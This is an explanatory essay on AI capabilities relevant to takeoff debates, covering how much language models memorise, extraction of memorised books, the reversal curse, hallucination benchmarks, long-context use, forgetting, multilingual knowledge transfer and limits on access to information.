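Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, with whom he broadly sympathises. He attributes three beliefs to enthusiasts: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each belief is about both the direction of change and its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and its effects more gradual.

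He thinks a sceptic should accept that AI is advancing quickly and that no mysterious property of the human mind prevents a machine from matching it. So far, people who expected more progress have been closer to right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

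A mathematical proof by an AI requires inference, but no secret information or control over other people. It is strong evidence against the view that machine reasoning will stop at the human level, and weaker evidence about hacking, persuasion or war. Williams does not claim that it settles the debate about takeoff speed, but he finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows conclusive either. He therefore thinks societies should give heavy weight to the chance that the enthusiasts are right when deciding what to do about AI.

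## Does a machine remember everything it has read and done?

Perfect recall plays little part in the arguments about takeoff, but it is the ability people most readily assume a computer has. How well a language model recalls information depends on whether that information is in its parameters, its context window or an outside store. The parameters lose most of the detail in the training data.

### How much fits in the parameters

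A correct answer does not prove that a model has memorised anything. If it gives the value of 2 to the power of 100, it may have stored the number or worked it out. To measure storage alone, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random strings, which contain no pattern to work out. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits of information and every 64-token string carried 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with the network's help. A network that has memorised a string predicts each token with near certainty, so almost nothing remains to be written down. The saving is the amount stored:

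stored information = bits to encode the data without the network − bits to encode it with the network.

The networks memorised small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the amount they memorised stopped rising at a limit that depended on the number of parameters. A network with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Across all sizes, the limit was around 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went unused.

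In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much networks memorize of facts rather than of strings of text. They invented up to 20 million people and described each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in ordinary sentences. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate the information in each biography, which was about 47 bits, including about 16 for the birth date. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, in a form they could use to answer questions.

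Neither figure is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues but with random labels. The random-string networks had at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a model with a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000.

Still, the conclusion for large models would hold even if the estimate were well off. At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 450 gigabytes. Meta trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that text takes up 60 terabytes, 133 times what a trillion parameters could hold. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only 7 terabytes, which is less than four bits per token and seems to assume heavy compression. Even at that size, a trillion-parameter model could store only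 about 6% of the text, and doing so would leave no capacity for grammar or reasoning.

So the parameters of such a model cannot provide near-perfect recall in the strong sense. A developer could build a network with 133 trillion parameters to hold everything, but there would be little point, because a few hard disks can store the same data exactly.

Facts take up much less room than text. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters could hold the biographies of over 40 billion invented people, about five times the world's population. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, some 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise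 every fact in Wikidata, a public database, after 100 passes through it.

Either way, the weak reading seems to hold for quantity, because 450 gigabytes is 3,600 times the billion bits that Bostrom cites for everything an adult brain stores.

### Books that models can recite

Although models lose most of the wording they read, they keep some of it remarkably well. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training, and cut each into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new passage every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.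 That is the product of 50 separate probabilities:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

The product is tiny unless the model gives nearly every correct token a probability close to 100%. If each correct token has a 90% chance, *p* is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, meaning the model would reproduce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

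A low threshold might count lucky guesses as recall, so the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, and on Phi 4, a model its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages that passed were widely copied quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices. In one novel from 2025, the most likely of the other passages had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

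The table shows how much of each of two books is in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel whose author sued Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
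| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from just its first few words. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 2% of most of the books in the sample, and only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection.

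Nobody fully understands why a model memorises one book and not another, but repetition is probably a large part of the reason. People quote famous books all over the web, so the same sentences appear many times in a model's training data. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from ordinary web text before training networks on it. Once the training set was large enough, the networks could complete passages from it no more often than passages they had not been trained on. A model's ability to recite a text therefore depends heavily on how often people have copied that text, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will need it.

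These results probably understate how much the models have stored. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold, and they mention later work in which models often produced a nearly exact version of a passage in one attempt, when getting it word for word would take about a thousand attempts. The models in the study also date from 2023 and 2024, and larger models generally memorise more.

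A person can match any one of these feats. Many Muslims know the whole Qur'an by heart, and it is about as long as the first *Harry Potter* book. But nobody can recite passages from as many texts as a model can.

### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A language model is least likely to retain rare facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their networks each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, storage fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1. A paraphrase counts as another showing, so a single pass through the web might include the capital of the United States a million times and an obscure fact in only one document.

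Useless text makes this worse. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the networks' capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold when each fact was shown 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each was shown 1,000 times. Adding a label such as "wikipedia.org" to the start of useful passages cut the twentyfold loss to twofold, because the networks learned which label marked useful text. A developer can therefore improve a model's memory for any subject by repeating and labelling the material, but someone has to choose the subject in advance.

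A model may be able to recall even a well-learned fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Training made the film's title more probable after the director's name. But when the test gave the description and the model had to supply the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts.

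Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to occur very often and most to occur rarely, which means that many facts appear in the training data in only one order.

A different training method helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared two models on a reversal task. GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text, scored about 80%, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored zero. Further training with a new method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva and colleagues trained a model on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and it did far better on reversed questions for the same amount of computation.

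It is unclear how much of the reversal curse remains in the parameters of the leading models of late 2026, but they can work around it. A model that has the sentence in its context window can use it in either direction, and one that can write out its reasoning can list candidate directors and check each in turn. The reversal curse is now a weak argument against machine memory in general, but it supports Good's view that finding the right statement is harder than storing it.

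### Guessing when memory fails

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares hallucinations to a student's guesses on a hard exam and traces them to two stages of a model's development.

The first errors come from the statistics of prediction. If a network cannot distinguish a true statement from plausible false ones, it will sometimes output false ones. For instance, a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so a model that has not retained the date can only guess among 365 possibilities and will almost certainly be wrong.

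Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual test scoring works against this. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores established benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

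If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one point and no answer scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built on this rule at the firm Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 subjects, including law, health and software, and are hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answer. The model cannot use the web or any other tool, and it is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

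The test's "hallucination rate" leaves the correct answers out altogether:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

When a model does not answer a question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, a partial answer or none. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 59% of these cases. The October results in the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

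These are not overall error rates, so GPT-6.2 Astra does not get 59% of the questions wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of them correctly. The next table divides 100 questions by outcome. The results for three 2025 models are calculated from the accuracy and other scores published by Jackson and colleagues, and those for Claude Fable 5.2 from the scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the test that has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

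| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort), 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, although it was tested on harder questions and gave about half as many wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can rise even when the model makes no additional mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 wrongly and declines 18. Its rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to nine of the questions it declined, it still makes 12 mistakes, but its rate rises to 12 out of 21, or 57%.

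Conversely, a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current test, at 8%. The rate measures how a model behaves when it reaches the limits of its knowledge, and users need to see it alongside accuracy.

How often models guess also varies too much to be a fixed property of neural networks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) that Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% within weeks, though the higher figure was for Carbon at high effort, and its rate at medium effort was also 4%. Artificial Analysis has adopted something close to the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its main index of model ability now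 gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and a separate 5% to not hallucinating.

On the weak reading, today's best models already have superhuman recall of facts. The best model correctly answers 79% of expert questions in 42 subjects without looking anything up, which no person could plausibly do. But on more than half of the questions it misses, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

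### Using a long text

A model does not need to have memorized the text in its context window, because the exact text is available while it works. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's window as a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, about ten books the length of the first *Harry Potter*.

A model can have a text in its context and still fail to use the right part of it. To choose each new token, the network weights every earlier token by how relevant it appears, and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. In a long text, the crucial line is one among hundreds of thousands. The network can easily match a question to that line if the question repeats its wording, but may give the line too little weight if the two are connected only by meaning or through several distant passages.

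Developers and testers have therefore moved on from asking models to find a single planted sentence. One test, which Artificial Analysis ran in 2025 and 2026, gives models documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and requires them to combine information from different places. Another, GraphWalks, fills the context window with a long list of links between meaningless labels. The model must follow the links from one label to find which others are a given number of steps away, so missing a single link can make the answer wrong. Huxiu reported that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% on GraphWalks.

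That is an impressive score for a neural network, though a short conventional program would get every answer right. A model that can write and run such a program doesn't need to follow the links itself. But this only works when someone can define exactly what counts as a link, which is rarely possible for a legal file or a patient's history.

Models also leave things out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-and-answer test for coding agents because it was more likely to omit key facts from its responses. Models can also make things up even when they are given source documents. In its version of a benchmark for legal work, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

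### Remembering its own work

Training a neural network on new experience, which seems the easiest way for a machine to remember it, can damage what the network learned earlier. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two parameters is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by a different parameter and adds the results, and that the parameters are 1 and 0.

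1. The old lesson is that inputs of 1 and 0 should give an output of 1. They do, since 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.
2. The new lesson is that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 0. At present, they give 1.
3. Training on the new lesson alone splits the correction equally between the parameters, which become 0.5 and −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 1 now correctly give 0.
4. The old inputs of 1 and 0 now give 0.5 instead of 1, so the network has lost half of the old lesson.

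Parameters of 1 and −1 would have satisfied both lessons, so the network had enough capacity to learn both. It forgot because the new training did not penalise errors on the old material. If training alternates between the two lessons, the parameters gradually approach 1 and −1.

Developers can use the same remedy on large models by mixing old material with new, but they have to keep the old material and pay for the computation to train on it again. They can also leave the original parameters unchanged and store new learning in a small set of added ones. Both methods are practical for occasional updates, but much less so after every conversation with every user. Constant updates would also risk leaking one customer's secrets to another, and people would be using a model that differed from the one the developer had tested.

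For these reasons, developers still update a model's parameters in batches. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in April, and OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Between updates, a model depends on memory tools to keep a record of its work. During a long programming task, what the model has read and done eventually fills its context window. OpenAI explains that its coding tool Codex used to deal with this by having the model summarise its work so far, and that each summary could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next. Notes may leave out something that matters later, but the earlier windows also remain searchable, so the model can still find a test result that it did not write down.

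A complete record takes little storage. A model that writes 100 tokens a second without a break produces about 3 billion tokens in a year. At four bytes each, they fit in 13 gigabytes, less than a cheap memory stick holds. But that is more than 3,000 times what fits in a context window of a million tokens, so the model can have a perfect record and still be able to use only a small fraction of it at once.

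Notes are also a limited substitute for learning. A new employee who inherits a predecessor's complete diary can look up any decision in it, but will still need weeks to become as good at the job. A model with good notes has to reread them in every new context window, and its skill stays the same until the next round of training. By late 2026, models in public use could retain much of what had happened to them, but most of what they learned after release was in notes that they or their software had written.

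### What search cannot supply

A superintelligence with a lossless store and a fast search engine would have no trouble with many of the things people forget. It could check the exact wording of a contract, find out who had approved a decision three years earlier, or confirm that a name appeared nowhere in a million pages. It would satisfy the strong reading of near-perfect recall for anything it had saved and knew how to ask for. (Much that matters never enters any record, however large the store.)

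A model needs some knowledge of its own to use external memory well. Jackson and colleagues observe that it has to understand a question's context and acronyms before it can search efficiently, and that a model with poor knowledge of its own limits will search unnecessarily and fail to search when it should. For example, a model that confidently remembers the wrong date has no reason to look it up. Hallucination is therefore a problem even for systems with excellent external memory, because the model's parameters usually determine when it consults that memory.

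It is harder still to notice a connection that nobody has asked about. Suppose a nurse records in March that a patient developed a rash after taking an antibiotic, and in November another doctor prescribes the same drug under a different brand name. Both records are stored, and a search for earlier reactions to the drug would find the first at once, but someone has to think of running that search. Hospitals can automate this check because they know that allergies matter, but no such check exists for a new kind of connection.

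Speed does not remove the difficulty. A store of a million documents contains about 500 billion pairs. If each document has 1,000 tokens, reading every pair means processing a quadrillion tokens, 67 times the 15 trillion that Meta used to train its model. A system with enormous computing power might manage that once, but finding a connection that runs through three documents would mean examining more than 160 quadrillion combinations. Any practical system has to pick out the few combinations worth examining, so it needs some way to judge what is relevant.

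The parameters are better suited to this than the store is. Whatever a network has learned can affect its next prediction without a query, so a model that has learned that the two brand names refer to one drug may connect the November prescription to the March note if both are in its context window. A stored file has no effect until something retrieves it. The store therefore depends on the parameters to suggest where to look, even though it keeps every word and they lose most of them.

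## Is it equally capable in every language?

A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored because the question is in the wrong language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025) describes a traveller who asks a model about the Sarwadharma inscription, an artefact from eastern Java. The model gives details such as the inscription's date, 1269, when asked in Indonesian, but its answers are poorer in Chinese or German.

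Fluency in every language involves more than grammar. A system might write every language correctly but have less knowledge available in some of them, or cost some speakers several times as much for the same work. Current models are better at writing correctly than at the other two, at least in languages with plenty of text.

### Languages with and without text

Ethnologue, a database of languages, lists 7,170 living ones. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, researchers can find web data for about 1,500, which leaves more than 5,500 with little or no presence online. Among those 1,500, the amount of data can range from a handful of web pages to billions.

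Leading models write and translate well in well-documented languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate text through other languages and back. Most leading models did well with East Asian, Near Eastern and Central European languages, though models that reason at length before answering were weaker on slang and informal text. In languages with little text, reasoning prevented some severe errors but could not supply words the model had never learned.

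Reasoning skill carries over between languages more easily than factual knowledge does. On Vals AI's *MGSM* (2026), a set of maths word problems in several languages, the best model scored 95.2% in January 2026, and the company has archived the test. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which reasoning that needed no outside facts transferred almost perfectly between languages, while factual recall transferred less well.

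### Does a fact learned in one language reach the others?

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts they had probably seen in only one language. Its 384 questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German films. Each question was translated into the other 11 languages, and models had to answer without looking anything up.

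The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the test language. The transfer score is the share of correctly answered original-language questions that the model also answers correctly in the test language.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
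| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% |

Dividing the first score by the second gives a model's accuracy in the original language, which was about 64% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So most of the newer model's gain came from better transfer. These scores may overstate how well the models transfer knowledge between languages, because a fact missing from the French Wikipedia may appear elsewhere in French.

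Transfer also depended heavily on the writing system. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, which use different scripts.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written by native speakers about topics of local interest. The best model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 34.4%, with a gap of almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. Its accuracy was about six points higher when the questions were in the local language than when they were in English. The average is low partly because an answer had to match a reference answer word for word to be marked correct.

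The models in both tests are now old. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams. They also translated every question into English and sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on a place. The table gives each model's accuracy in the original language, then in English.

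| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as mathematics | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 |
| Answer varies by country, such as the voting age | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 |
| Widely documented fact about a place | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 |

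All three models did worse in English, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply understood English best, though most of the smaller open models did better in English. Translation probably explains some of the loss, since scores fell even in mathematics, and a translated question about the voting age may no longer make clear which country it concerns. But the models lost five or six points more on facts from local sources than on questions with the same answer everywhere. Much of what they had learned about a place was easier for them to recall in its own language.

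Nobody could sit exams in 91 languages and get three quarters of the answers right, so these results are enough for the weak reading of fluency, which requires only that a system work in more languages than any person has mastered.

### Missing knowledge or unreliable recall?

A model that fails in Hebrew on a question it can answer in Hindi may have no connection between the fact and the Hebrew words, or it may have a weak one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found hardly any connection in small models. They invented 2,048 facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each into the training text up to 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then fitted a line to the results:

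accuracy in language A = *α* + *β*<sub>A</sub> × (mentions in A) + *β*<sub>B</sub> × (mentions in B).

The ratio *β*<sub>B</sub>/*β*<sub>A</sub> compares the value of a mention in the other language with that of a mention in the language of the question. For English and Arabic it was 0.9%, so a model needed about 110 mentions in the other language to gain as much as from one in the question's language. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio rose to 5.9%.

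English and Arabic differ in many ways, so Gaber and colleagues repeated the experiment with two copies of English. The copies had the same grammar and words, but every token had a different number in the second copy, so nothing about the tokens indicated that the two versions of "bicycle" were related. Virtually nothing carried over this time either. When the researchers made each pair of matching tokens share half of the parameters that represent them, the ratio rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to stop knowledge from carrying over, which helps to explain why transfer is easier between languages with the same alphabet. A name can have the same tokens in German and Indonesian text, but usually not in Portuguese and Japanese.

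In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with real facts. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned the people and places in their test. Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian.

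In large models, however, the gap between languages seems to come mostly from inconsistent answers rather than missing knowledge. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) put each question to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models ten times. One question was when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was founded. The correct answer, 1992, comes from a Hindi source. If the fact were unavailable in other languages, the wrong answers should have been more or less random, but they clustered around the right year. The researchers estimate that inconsistency accounts for about 90% of the differences between languages on the ECLeKTic questions. Combining several answers brought the languages closer together and improved transfer by up to 12 points.

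The two findings are compatible because the small models saw only two languages and never the same document in both, while a large model's training data includes many translations and bilingual pages, which give it some chance to link the two sets of tokens. But the link is often weak. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, studied five open reasoning models and found that accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the original source shared a script, after allowing for how well each model read the language. After they accounted for script, whether the two languages were related, or even the same, made no significant difference. Giving a model the key name in its original script raised accuracy by only about two points when the scripts differed.

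### Why some languages cost more

Developers usually choose a model's tokens with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, the basic units of computer text, and finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of writing. That pair becomes a new token, and the procedure repeats until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 tokens or more. If most of the sample is English, most of the tokens will be English words and word parts. A common English word then takes one token, while a common Tamil word may take several. In the worst case, the model processes Tamil byte by byte, and each Tamil character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

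The number of tokens needed for the same text can differ greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, fitted about 1.2 characters of Tamil into a token, and Gemini fitted about 4.2, so the same Tamil document used about three and a half times as many tokens in Claude. Developers charge by the token, so this raises the cost relative to the listed price. It also slows answers and reduces how much text fits in the context window. Gemini's figure shows that this disadvantage is not inherent in Tamil, and a developer can reduce it by giving the language more of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

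### One grammar book

Most languages have too little text for a model to learn them in training, but linguists have described many of them. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than half of all languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a language from such materials alone. They chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. With the community's permission, they gave models a grammar of about 500 pages by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English.

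The comparison used Tanzer himself rather than a native speaker. According to NLP News, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the other materials for reference. He beat every model tested, including the best, Claude 2. Few models at the time could take in the whole book. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could in early 2024, and it came close to his level.

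Aycock and colleagues doubted that the model had learned the language by studying its rules, because the grammar also contains more than 1,000 translated example sentences. They separated the examples from the explanations and gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely a translation matches the letters and words of a reference translation.

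| Material supplied | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, yet they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss. Scores rose with the number of test words that appeared in the material, so the explanations probably helped mainly by including more of those words. A small translation program trained on the examples for an hour translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the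 whole book.

Newer models can follow grammatical rules, at least when there are few of them. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) invented pairs of languages and gave GPT-5 the complete rules and vocabulary, with no example translations. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules (including one for each word) approached the several thousand that a human language needs. Unfamiliar word order caused it little trouble. It typically erred by choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated.

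Training can improve this skill. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, rewarded a small model for good translations made using supplied grammar passages, dictionary entries and examples in other languages. Its score for translating into Kalamang, which was not among the training languages, rose from 26 to 35 on a similar scale. The strongest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, so the leading models of late 2026 could probably do better with the same book.

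### What more data can and cannot fix

Much of the present gap looks temporary. Developers can collect more text, share tokens between languages and train models to consider how a name might look in another script. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent before training, which raised the value of a mention in the other language from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%, still far from full sharing. Search helps much more, because a system that can find a fact on a Hindi page does not need to have linked that fact to Hebrew in its parameters. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia passage, its overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%.

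Speech models could extend this to languages that people mainly speak rather than write, many of which have no standard spelling. The models would still need recordings and someone who can explain what the speakers mean. A learner who knows the rules of Kalamang can work out the form of a new sentence, but not the name of a fish that appears in no dictionary or recording. Languages with very few speakers may die out before anyone collects such words.

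Other meanings depend on local practice. A dictionary may translate a kinship term as "uncle" without recording which uncle must pay for a wedding, or when it would be rude to use the word. Speakers establish these customs through how they live, and the customs change. However well a model reasons, it can learn about those changes only through contact with the speakers or with what they record.

Present systems do not meet the strong reading, which requires a native speaker's command of every language that has left enough material to learn from. They may be close to it for formal writing in the best-documented languages, but their knowledge still varies with the language of the question, and they make poor use of a grammar book that a determined amateur could learn from. For the smallest languages, it would be hard to tell whether a system had reached that standard. Aycock and colleagues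 relied on automatic scores because they could not feasibly recruit proficient Kalamang speakers to judge the translations.

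## How much of the world's information could it reach?

Total access to information, on the strong reading, would take a key to every archive in existence. Even that key would open only what somebody had put into an archive. Take the depth of water in a village well. A superintelligence could look it up only if seven conditions held:

1. Someone has observed it, by lowering a tape into the well.
2. Someone has recorded it, perhaps in a notebook.
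3. The record is digital, because someone typed or scanned the page.
4. A network reaches the computer that holds it.
5. The village council permits outsiders to use it.
6. It is up to date, so the water has not fallen since.
7. It is true, because whoever held the tape read it correctly.

Nobody can count facts, so the share that passes all seven conditions can't be known. If each condition removed only a fifth of the facts that had passed the earlier ones, the seven together would leave about 21% (0.8⁷).

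### What people have not observed or written down

Many facts fail the first condition because nobody has looked. Mora, Tittensor and colleagues estimated in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* (2011) that Earth has about 8.7 million species, excluding bacteria and other simple cells. Biologists had catalogued about 1.2 million of them, or 14%. In many other fields, observation requires an experiment, and a machine cannot look up the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

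The forum essay *Limits to Learning* treats access to information as the real ceiling on intelligence, for machines as well as people. Its author believes that knowledge comes from trying things in the world and mostly failing, and asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most researchers would probably take the papers. The choice is a little unfair, though, because those papers would contain fifty years of other people's thinking as well as their data.

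People also observe a great deal that they never write down. In the classic account of why this matters, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek asked whether a central planning office could run an economy as well as a market does. The office would need "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living from the empty or half-filled holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route. If the shipper knows that a ship will leave on Thursday with room to spare, that knowledge is worth money only until Thursday. The office could ask every port for reports, but they would arrive late, and its clerks would have to lump together ships that differ in ways that matter to someone with cargo to send.

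Hayek's answer was to let people with local knowledge make the decisions, using prices to learn the little they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they have heard about the mine. A machine can read prices as well as anyone, but a price combines what many people know and doesn't show what any one of them knows.

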